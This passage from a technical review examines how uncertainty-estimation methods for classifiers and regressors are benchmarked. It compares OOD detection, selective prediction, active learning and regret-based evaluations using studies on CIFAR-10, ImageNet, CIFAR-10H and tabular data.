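Repeated labels can solve part of the problem. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), a paper on regression, shows that a model trained on one label per input cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, and proposes training on two independent labels for each input. For example, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, but two tosses of a coin with either two heads or two tails always match. A model that predicts both labels together can express this difference through how often it predicts they will match. Because the labels are independent given the input, any predicted matches beyond what independence would produce reflect the model's uncertainty about the true distribution.

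On synthetic data, changing the amount of noise did not affect this measure of epistemic uncertainty. Far from the training data, however, the epistemic and noise estimates may have been strongly correlated, and the paper advises largely disregarding the noise estimate there. So even with the right kind of labels, the separation was least clear on the inputs that OOD benchmarks use.

### How much the estimates overlap

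Mucsányi and colleagues tested the separation on image classifiers, comparing 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet, where the other had memory and stability problems. On ImageNet, they trained every method for 50 epochs from the same pretrained ResNet-50, tuned each method's settings, and repeated the best version with five random seeds. The ranking of methods differs across the benchmark's 13 tasks.

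Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, so their total entropy can be split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if the images have the same order under both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. An alternative formula for the split gave similar results.

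Some of this overlap follows from the arithmetic. Both parts are at least zero and add up to the total, so both are low for an easy image with a total entropy of 0.01 nats. A test set with many easy images and a few hard ones therefore tends to produce a positive correlation between them, even if the entropy of the hard images is divided accurately.

True epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may also be correlated. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model's epistemic uncertainty should be higher on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, and found at most 0.45. They concluded that correlations above 0.78 come from the formulas rather than from ImageNet.

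The separation worked better with two unrelated scores, the Mahalanobis distance for epistemic uncertainty and an ordinary network's output for aleatoric uncertainty, which had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the benchmark's best detector of corrupted images but had almost no relation to annotator disagreement, whereas nearly all the other methods had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement.

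But even a random number, which contains no information about the model's knowledge, would have a correlation of about zero with any aleatoric estimate. The evidence that the Mahalanobis score is epistemic comes from an OOD detection task in which the OOD images were ImageNet photographs corrupted at severity level two. The method had used corruptions of that kind to fit its settings, and its advantage disappeared at level three. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that the standard split gives two similar rankings, but not that their alternative measures epistemic uncertainty.

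In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that the amount of ambiguity in the data affects how well the two uncertainties can be separated. They studied segmentation, the task of outlining objects in an image, and used disagreement between human raters to test aleatoric estimates and shifted images to test epistemic ones. On artificial spheres and cubes, where they could control the blur, only the aleatoric measures captured the ambiguity. On lung scans, where raters disagreed mostly about the edges of nodules, the epistemic measures often captured it too.

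Epistemic measures detected shifted images better than the other measures on every dataset tested, and their advantage grew with the amount of ambiguity in the familiar data. A pair of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where few familiar images are ambiguous, is therefore a poor test of the separation.

### Benchmarks with a known truth

Synthetic problems avoid the need for OOD detection because the researcher generates the labels and so knows the correct uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, used one such problem, a one-dimensional regression. On the left, the true function swings rapidly and the labels have almost no noise. On the right, the function is smooth and the noise is large. A good estimate would therefore show epistemic uncertainty on the left and aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

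On the left side, the networks in a deep ensemble had not learned the swings, and the ensemble's noise estimate included the resulting error. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and training adjusts the variance to match the average squared distance between the labels and the mean. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every network's mean is 0.5 too low, the best-fitting variance is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26. The networks' means are identical, so the epistemic estimate is zero. The correct values are 0.01 for the noise and 0.25 for the error that better knowledge would remove.

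Jiménez and colleagues also argue that common methods capture only part of the remaining epistemic uncertainty. Members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights but learn from the same data, so their disagreement measures how much the result depends on the training procedure but leaves out how much it would change with another sample of data. Training the members on resampled data would capture some of that change.

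Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, did this on a larger scale (*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, 2026). They kept the real inputs of 13 tabular datasets but generated the labels from a known distribution over functions, plus noise of known size. They varied the type of function, the noise and the coverage of the training data to create 312 tasks. Because they know the distribution that generated the functions, they can compute which functions remain plausible given the training data.

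Their main target for epistemic uncertainty under squared loss is

variance of the plausible functions at x + (average of the plausible functions at x − model's prediction)²

If the plausible functions have an average of 3 and a variance of 1 at some input, and the model predicts 5, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + (5 − 3)² = 5. If we compared the prediction only with the true function, and the true value happened to be 5, the epistemic uncertainty would be zero even though the prediction was not well justified.

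Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods both end in a Gaussian process, and one is a variant of SNGP. An evidential network and a network trained to predict its own loss did worst, so the evidential estimates were poor even as a ranking. All methods followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the full target, which suggests they miss the target's second term.

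When epistemic uncertainty means only the variance, the true epistemic and aleatoric values had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.36 for the neural network ensemble, 0.57 for the evidential network, and 1.00 for one method based on decision trees. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, relative to the correlation between the true values, the overlap is less severe than earlier work suggested.

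This does not show that the classification methods separate the two uncertainties, because 0.42 is close to the unavoidable correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues had already allowed for. The better results more likely come from regression networks usually having a separate output for the noise, while a classifier computes both estimates from the same class probabilities.

Wizgall and colleagues also tested OOD detection directly. They trained the methods on white wines and measured how well each epistemic estimate separated red wines from held-out white ones. They then repeated the test on red and white wines matched for distance from the training data.

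| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP (Gaussian process) | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP variant | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Neural network ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all wines, the benchmark's ranking of the methods was close to their ranking against the known truth (rank correlation about 0.78). This is the best evidence so far in favour of the benchmark, though the simple distance score did as well as any method. After matching, the correlation fell to between about 0 and 0.3, and the ensemble came first, although VLGP and the SNGP variant followed the true uncertainty much more closely within the white wines.

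Wizgall and colleagues used a Gaussian process as a reference, and it still gave the matched red wines higher uncertainty than the white ones, so a good estimate should have separated them to some degree. This result comes from only one pair of datasets, but it suggests that the benchmark ranks methods well when the foreign data are clearly far from the training data and epistemic uncertainty grows with distance. When the foreign data differ in subtler ways, the ranking may depend on the choice of dataset.

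### Does a shared error count as uncertainty?

The two benchmarks with a known truth treat a model's systematic error, or bias, as part of its epistemic uncertainty. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, disagree. They start from the expected loss when the outcomes come from the model's own predictions and the true probabilities take the place of the forecast. The loss is high if the model often predicts outcomes that are unlikely in reality. For logarithmic loss and an ensemble, it splits exactly:

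expected loss = KL(p̄‖p) + mutual information + average model entropy

Here p̄ is the ensemble's average prediction and p the true probabilities. Two models that predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 have an average of 0.5/0.5. If the true probabilities are 0.8/0.2, the three terms are 0.223, 0.368 and 0.325, which add up to 0.916 nats. The second and third are the standard epistemic and aleatoric measures. Only the first, the bias, requires knowing the true probabilities. Alamri and colleagues regard the bias as a comparison with reality rather than part of the model's uncertainty, so they expect uncertainty estimates to miss it.

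They also show that disagreement isn't always epistemic. If a hospital will use one of several models but has not decided which, disagreement between them is uncertainty about that choice. If it always uses their average, it has no choice to make, and the same 0.368 nats is part of the entropy of a single predictor. The total is 0.916 nats in both cases.

The dispute about bias is partly about definitions, but the choice changes what a benchmark rewards. Alamri and colleagues are right that no calculation on an ensemble's predictions alone can reveal an error that all its members share. Comparing an estimate with the variance of the plausible functions is therefore the fairer test of a disagreement-based method. But a shared error harms a doctor who relies on the prediction as much as any other error does, and regret includes it. If the estimate is meant to decide which cases to pass to the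 doctor, a target that leaves out bias would give a perfect score to a method that misses some of the most dangerous ones.

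## Why do benchmark rankings of uncertainty methods disagree?

A method can rank first on one benchmark and last on another. The feature-density method DDU had an AUROC of 0.979 for separating SVHN from CIFAR-10 in its original paper, but only 0.663 in tests by Postels and colleagues. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found it the worst method at detecting corrupted photographs, but in a large comparison published by Hofman and colleagues in November 2026, it ranked eighth of 24 on one group of out-of-distribution datasets for ImageNet and near the bottom on another.

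Some of these contradictions come from chance or flawed comparisons. Others arise because the tests measure different things, so more careful experiments would not remove them.

### Changing the training data

Mucsányi and colleagues ran the same 13 tasks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet and calculated the rank correlation between the two orderings of the methods.

| Task | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
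|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE) | 0.610 |
| Ranking wrong predictions above right ones | 0.515 |
| Detecting corrupted images | 0.368 |
| Classification accuracy | 0.220 |
| Matching disagreement among human annotators | 0.084 |

The correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings was 0.5 or lower on nine of the 13 tasks. The accuracy ranking hardly carried over either, and nobody disputes how to measure accuracy, so the way the tasks measure uncertainty can't explain all of the reordering. Besides the dataset, the two experiments differed in architecture, and the CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights while the ImageNet networks started from pretrained ones.

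In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared four detection methods using the same architecture on 16 dataset pairs, drawn from three training sets and seven out-of-distribution sets. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images. In the table, ODIN is maximum softmax probability (MSP) after temperature scaling with a large, fixed temperature.

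| Comparison | Pairs won, all training data | Pairs won, a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis distance against MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| ODIN against MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The researchers attribute the collapse of the Mahalanobis distance to its covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well; ODIN does not use one. Averaging over more out-of-distribution datasets would not show which method is better, because that depends on the amount of training data.

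### Changing the foreign data

Tajwar and colleagues also built two small 2D datasets to show how the out-of-distribution data can determine which detection score performs better. They compared the confidence of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches classified the in-distribution test points perfectly.

In the first dataset, the foreign points were far from both the training points and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so confidence had an AUROC of 0, while distance had an AUROC of 1. In the second dataset, the foreign points were close to the boundary, and a few stray familiar points were close to them. Confidence had an AUROC of 1 and distance had an AUROC of 0.325. Both scores worked as designed in both datasets, but they respond to different kinds of unfamiliarity.

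The same thing happens with real images. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested vision transformers under several kinds of shift. The models were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs below measure how well each score ranks failures above correct predictions, with every image of a new class counted as a failure.

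| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.903 | 0.830 |
| Corrupted images | 0.873 | 0.818 |
| Unseen members of known groups | 0.818 | 0.576 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.897 | 0.947 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranked first only on new classes, the only kind of shift in the usual benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues found that, across all their datasets, methods from the detection literature performed best mainly on classes that look very different from the training data.

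Even the strength of a single shift can change the ranking. Mucsányi and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis distance for ImageNet photographs corrupted at severity two. At severity three, two kinds of ensemble overtook it, and at severities four and five it did worse than a plain network, because the other methods improved more as the corruption got stronger.

### One set of predictions, several scores

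An ensemble produces several class distributions per image, and calculating an AUROC requires reducing them to one number. In this example, two ensembles, each with two networks, classify a clear familiar image, an ambiguous familiar image and a foreign image. Each prediction is the probability that one network gives to the first of two classes.

| | Clear image | Ambiguous image | Foreign image |
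|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A, predictions | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.2 |
| Ensemble A, total entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| Ensemble A, mutual information | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Ensemble B, predictions | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Ensemble B, total entropy | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Ensemble B, mutual information | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |

Ensemble B beats A by total entropy but loses to it by mutual information, although the networks are the same in both comparisons. By total entropy, B's foreign image has the highest score of the three, for an AUROC of 1, while A's scores just below the ambiguous image, for an AUROC of 0.5. By mutual information, A has an AUROC of 1, and B gets 0.25 because its foreign image ties with the clear one and scores below the ambiguous one.

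Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen such scores for each method and reported the best one for each task. The best score for detecting corrupted images varied between methods and often wasn't a measure of disagreement. On ImageNet, the aleatoric part of the standard split almost always detected corrupted images better than the epistemic part did. A shallow ensemble, which has several output layers on one shared network, was the best of the methods that output a distribution over class probabilities, but it did only about as well as a plain network when scored by mutual information. Choosing the best of up to fourteen scores also gives these methods an advantage over methods that have only one.

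Jaeger and colleagues found a similar effect with Monte Carlo dropout. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average entropy of the sampled predictions separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.962. Mutual information, calculated from the same kind of samples, reached 0.904.

The theory did better on tabular data. Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, scored a deep ensemble on seven tabular datasets. They created the out-of-distribution data by splitting on one feature. For example, they trained an income classifier on men and treated women as out-of-distribution.

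| Score | Detecting errors | Detecting foreign data |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.798 | 0.506 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.748 | 0.579 |
| Distance to the ten nearest training examples | not tested | 0.639 |

Here, epistemic uncertainty was better than total uncertainty at detecting out-of-distribution data but worse at detecting errors, which is expected if errors can come from either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. But a distance measure that doesn't use the model detected out-of-distribution data better than both. The low AUROCs also don't prove that the uncertainty estimates are bad, because a model trained on men may have learned enough to predict many women's incomes.

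### Accuracy mixed in with uncertainty

Many uncertainty methods change the classifier itself. A method that makes the classifier worse can look better at detecting errors, because some of the added errors are easy to detect.

Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which adds a component to a trained classifier to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The original ConfidNet paper reported that it detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. To measure error detection and accuracy together, they used the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which averages the error rate on accepted predictions over all possible thresholds for abstaining, so lower is better.

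| CIFAR-100 | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| AUROC for ranking errors | 0.875 | 0.889 |
| AURC | 0.0670 | 0.0727 |

ConfidNet ranks its own errors better, but a user who lets the model abstain would see fewer undetected errors with dropout. Mucsányi and colleagues found the same pattern with evidential networks, which were the best at ranking errors on ImageNet but were no longer the best when the metric also included accuracy.

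Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Suppose two scores each rank ten predictions by confidence, and two of the ten are wrong. The first score ranks the mistakes first and last, and the second ranks them fourth and fifth. When the model accepts only its most confident prediction, the first score has an error rate of 100%, which greatly raises its average. Its AURC is 0.303, against 0.194 for the second score.

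Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones. The first score now gets 0.110 and the second 0.130, so their order reverses. When they tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking on five.

### Tuning and rounding

Some methods have settings that work best when tuned on out-of-distribution data. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method can add a small perturbation to each image, and Tajwar and colleagues found no principled way to choose its size without out-of-distribution examples. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on SVHN, the best size for ODIN was 0.01 when the network was trained on all the training data and 0.1 when it was trained on a tenth of it. Each value gave poor results in the other setting.

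They found that tuning could reverse a ranking. With little training data and no tuning, their own distance-based method beat the Mahalanobis distance on 10 of the 16 pairs. When they let the Mahalanobis method use whichever of eleven perturbation sizes worked best on each foreign set, it won 10 of the 16. A user who doesn't know which foreign inputs to expect could not choose the size this way.

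Jaeger and colleagues found a less obvious flaw when they stored their results at lower numerical precision to save disk space. Computers usually store class probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything between about 0.99999994 and 1. A very confident network therefore gives many images a probability of exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82% of the scores. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. A new method could appear to beat MSP by several points only because its score doesn't round to 1.

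### The *probly* benchmark

Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods and a plain network on ImageNet, and slightly more methods on CIFAR-10, using the same protocol. They used each method's epistemic score for OOD detection and its total uncertainty for selective prediction, where the model abstains on its most uncertain inputs. The selective prediction column shows the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of rejected inputs, so higher is better. The other columns show AUROCs.

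| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | Selective prediction, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.916 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
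| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 |

The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It builds a credal set from the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class, and its epistemic score is the range of entropy within that set. This score beat the ensemble's epistemic score on all four groups of out-of-distribution data. The wrapper did worse at selective prediction, where it also combines the networks' predictions differently.

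On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, temperature scaling scored slightly higher than the ensemble, though it uses only one network and has no information about other plausible models. One ensemble whose members share part of their network had AUROCs of about 0.50 for OOD detection on the CIFAR-10 sets, no better than chance, but matched the plain network at selective prediction.

The active-learning comparison measured average accuracy as the labelled set grew. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 0.843, compared with 0.815 for a plain network when images were chosen for labelling because its top two classes scored closest. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of this lead to the ensemble being a better classifier, since it matched the plain network even with randomly chosen images. On one of the two tabular datasets, average accuracy was 0.783 when examples were chosen by the ensemble's epistemic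 uncertainty, 0.857 when they were chosen by its total uncertainty, and 0.875 for a plain network with randomly chosen examples.

Much of the ordering is still stable. Rank correlations calculated from the published ImageNet averages are about 0.87 between near and far sets and 0.76 between far sets and selective prediction. The correlation between the far sets of ImageNet and those of CIFAR-10 is about 0.73. Mucsányi and colleagues report a much lower correlation, 0.368, for detecting corrupted images, in a ranking that included several scores for each method. DDU alone accounts for more than half of the disagreement between near and far ImageNet sets, measured by squared rank differences.

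### Which disagreements are noise?

Hofman and colleagues ran each method three times and reported the spread. If the spreads s₁ and s₂ of two methods are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3).

| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling minus plain network, CIFAR-10 far | +0.007 | 0.009 |
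| DDU minus plain network, ImageNet far | +0.019 | 0.006 |
| DDU minus plain network, ImageNet near | −0.096 | 0.007 |
| Credal wrapper minus deep ensemble, ImageNet near | +0.017 | 0.001 |

The first difference could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence for ranking those two methods on far CIFAR-10 sets. DDU's change in rank is very unlikely to be chance. It does better than the plain network on far sets and much worse on near sets, which suggests that the two groups test different abilities. The ImageNet standard errors are probably too small, because the runs started from the same pretrained weights and so omit the variation from new pretraining.

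Noise matters most where scores are close to the maximum. On CIFAR-10, 24 of the 27 entries for selective prediction lie between 0.986 and 0.997. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a ranking hides such small gaps. In their own results, one method ranked first of twelve on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with an AURC of 0.00522, just ahead of dropout's 0.00523, but last on corrupted ones.

Neither explanation fits DDU's two results on SVHN, which differ by 0.316. Both used the same datasets and metric, and the gap is far larger than any spread between runs in the *probly* results. If the cause is the network and its training, repeating one team's experiment with new random seeds would not reveal it, because every run would use the same network and training setup.

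## Do OOD rankings agree with a direct measure of reducible error?

When two benchmarks rank the same methods differently, neither can show which ranking is right. Paplhám and colleagues therefore compared them with a more direct measure of reducible error, the regret, which is how far a prediction falls short of the best possible one. They estimated it from the spread of labels on images that many people had labelled. They then checked whether the methods that separate out-of-distribution datasets well also assign high epistemic uncertainty where the regret is high. On CIFAR-10, the ranking by out-of-distribution detection was almost unrelated to the ranking by how well uncertainty matched regret.

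### How regret works

Suppose the true probability that a blurry picture shows a cat is 0.7, the only alternative is a dog, and a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. With the logarithmic loss, the model's expected loss is

−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765 nats

The best possible predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 and still has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.154 nats are the regret, which a better model could have avoided. In general, the regret under this loss is KL(p‖q), where p is the true distribution over the classes and q is the model's.

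Regret depends on the loss. For the same picture:

| Loss | Model | Best possible predictor | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| Brier | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 0/1 (counts wrong answers) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last row is zero because both predictors answer "cat". Someone who only needs the name of the animal loses nothing by using this overconfident model.

A model's regret can't be calculated from its predictions alone, because it depends on the unknown p. A Bayesian model can be used to calculate the average regret over its posterior distribution for p. Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to 0.7 and 0.9, so the model predicts 0.8. Its regret is 0.028 nats if p is 0.7 and 0.037 if p is 0.9, for an average of 0.032. The mutual information is also 0.032 nats, since the entropy of the average prediction is 0.500 and the average entropy of the two candidates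 is 0.468. Under logarithmic loss, mutual information always equals the expected regret under the posterior. Under squared loss, the expected regret equals the variance of the plausible models' mean predictions.

Mutual information no longer matches the regret if the true value is not among the plausible values. If the true probability in this example is 0.3, the regret is 0.583 nats, but the mutual information is still 0.032.

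### Abstaining because of regret

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) bases a rule for abstaining on regret, the part of a predictor's loss that a perfectly informed predictor would have avoided. The classical rule, which Chow introduced in 1970, abstains when a prediction's expected loss exceeds a fixed penalty. When only regret counts as loss, the best policy is to abstain exactly when the expected regret exceeds the penalty.

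The epistemic rule makes sense when abstaining means asking someone better informed, while the classical rule is right when abstaining means avoiding a risky action altogether. If a disease progresses at random and the model already predicts the odds correctly, the model may abstain under the classical rule, but it will make a prediction under the epistemic rule because no expert could do better.

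Franc and Paplhám tested the idea only on simulated regression problems where the true function was a cubic polynomial and the exact posterior was available. Over 3,000 trials, abstaining on the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest average regret on the accepted inputs at every training set size. Total uncertainty did almost as well with little data, when most of the uncertainty was epistemic, but with more data it mainly reflected the noise.

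### The best score for each task

Paplhám and colleagues use the same framework to work out which score would solve each of the usual tests perfectly.

| Task | Best possible score for an input | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Likelihood ratio of the foreign to the training density | The inputs only |
| Active learning, one label | Expected error reduction: how much a label here would lower the retrained model's average error | The retrained model on all test inputs |
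| Selective prediction | The model's expected loss (aleatoric part plus regret) | The current model at this input |
| Regret task | The regret | The current model at this input |

The likelihood ratio is optimal for OOD detection by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and it doesn't depend on the labels or the classifier. Expected error reduction depends on regret, but it sums the changes in regret over the whole test distribution. A model may have high regret at an input that resembles few others, and labelling that input would reduce the model's average error only slightly.

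In a second formulation of active learning, the goal is to obtain the label that would provide the most information about the model's parameters. Mutual information is the best score for this, so in this one case the same score works for both active learning and estimating regret under logarithmic loss.

To show how much the optimal scores can differ, Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem with a known true function, noise and training data density. The function oscillates fast and has little noise on the left. Further along is a gap where training data are very rare, and on the right the noise is large. They fitted a model to 50 points and, for each of the five optimal scores, selected the 20% of inputs with the highest values.

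Selective prediction picked the noisy region, OOD detection picked the gap, and the regret score picked the places where the fitted curve was wrong. The sets for selective prediction and regret had about 40% of their inputs in common. Selective prediction shared at most about 2% with OOD detection or either form of active learning, less than the 20% expected from random sets. The example proves that the tasks can disagree even with perfect information. It can't show how often they disagree on real data, because the regions were designed to make the scores differ.

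### Selective prediction and regret as one family

Selective prediction and the regret task are more closely related to each other than to the rest. Suppose a hospital wants a model to handle as many cases as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret on those cases below fixed limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the best policy accepts an input when

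(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × regret

is below a threshold, for some λ between ½ and 1. Both quantities are the true ones, not estimates. At λ = ½ the two parts count equally, and the policy is ordinary selective prediction. At λ = 1 only the regret counts. The weight on regret is never the smaller one because regret uses up both limits, whereas aleatoric uncertainty uses up only the limit on loss.

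For example, an image might be equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the model predicts 50/50. Its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.693 nats and its regret is zero. Another image clearly shows a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. Its aleatoric uncertainty is zero and its regret is 0.598 nats. Selective prediction rejects the ambiguous image first, while the regret task rejects the clear one first. The order reverses at λ ≈ 0.54, so weighting regret only slightly more than aleatoric uncertainty can change which image is rejected first.

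If the same images have high aleatoric uncertainty and high regret, every λ gives much the same order, and a benchmark on those images can't show whether a method separates the two.

### Images with many labels

Measuring regret on real images requires an estimate of the true label probabilities. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the CIFAR-10H dataset, which contains 511,400 judgments from paid online workers, about 51 for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree more about such small images. Paplhám and colleagues treat the share of votes for each class as its true probability.

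They also used APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with several guesses of each person's age, and eight real-world datasets from the DCIC collection. *Is one annotation enough?* by Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) presents the DCIC collection, which covers subjects such as plankton and tree species. For DCIC, the foreign images came from the collection's other datasets. For APPA-REAL, the near set contained faces of dolls, animals and drawn figures, and the far sets contained ordinary photographs of objects and places.

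The experiment compared fourteen methods from the *probly* package. For each method, the researchers let the model abstain on the images with the highest epistemic estimates and measured the average regret on the rest, for every possible share of accepted images. They plotted regret against that share and rescaled the area under the curve so that a perfect ordering of the images scores 0 and a random one scores 1. This keeps a method from scoring better just because its classifier is more accurate.

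For each pair of tasks, the table gives the rank correlation between the two orderings of the methods. The DCIC figures are medians over the datasets where the regret ranking was stable.

| Pair of rankings | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near OOD | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Regret and far OOD | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
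| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Near OOD and far OOD | 0.92 | not tested | 0.74 |
| Regret, two random seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The OOD tests agree well with each other, and repeating the regret test with another seed gives nearly the same ranking on CIFAR-10H. Random variation in training therefore doesn't explain why the OOD tests disagree with the regret test on that dataset.

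These are some of the individual CIFAR-10H results, with each method's rank among the fourteen in brackets. SWAG keeps training a finished network and builds its set of plausible models from snapshots taken during that extra training. NatPN is a single network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Regret score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
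| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) | 0.370 (3) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) | 1.858 (14) |

NatPN ranks last and does worse than a random ordering on all three measures. Without it, the correlations between regret and OOD detection, calculated from the published ranks, fall from 0.18 to −0.03 for the near set and from 0.04 to −0.20 for the far sets. This fits the modest defence of the benchmark as a minimum check, because OOD detection separated out the one method whose estimates were badly wrong but didn't help to order the other thirteen.

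The disagreement was larger on DCIC for DDU, which scores images by how unusual their features are. DDU had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen methods, 0.921, but ranked fourteenth on regret, with a score of 0.949, barely better than random. On the MiceBone dataset, it was the best method at detecting OOD images (AUROC 0.974) and the worst on regret (1.184). Among that dataset's in-distribution images, the ones with unusual features were not the ones the classifier got wrong.

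### Total uncertainty found the regret just as well

Paplhám and colleagues also repeated the regret test with each method's aleatoric and total estimates. Under logarithmic loss on CIFAR-10H, the epistemic estimate was not better than total uncertainty for any of the fourteen methods. The deep ensemble scored 0.478 with its epistemic estimate and 0.450 with either its aleatoric or total estimate. The gap was much larger under 0/1 loss, where the ensemble scored 0.347 with its epistemic estimate and 0.066 with total uncertainty. That epistemic estimate is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class, so it can't rank most of the images.

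This fits the standard split poorly, because mutual information is supposed to be the model's expected regret. One reason is that the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret were strongly correlated (0.87) across the CIFAR-10H images. The networks made most of their errors on images that people found ambiguous, so the aleatoric estimate also predicted the regret.

The 0.87 also weakens the argument that a high correlation between estimates proves they fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45, but on CIFAR-10H even perfect estimates would be almost as correlated as many real ones.

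The data therefore rarely allow a test of the separation. Pig and Treeversity#6 in DCIC are two exceptions, because the loss and the regret order their images differently. On Treeversity#6, regret made up only 23% of the loss of networks trained on the full vote distributions, and the rankings by regret and by selective prediction had a correlation of 0.25. Separate estimates could have helped on these two datasets, but combining a method's two estimates in the best possible proportion brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than using its better single score.

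### How direct is the measure?

Fifty votes give only an estimate of the true label probabilities. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.98, there is a 36% chance that all 50 people say "cat". A model that predicts 0.9 would then appear to have a regret of 0.105 nats, although its actual regret is 0.051.

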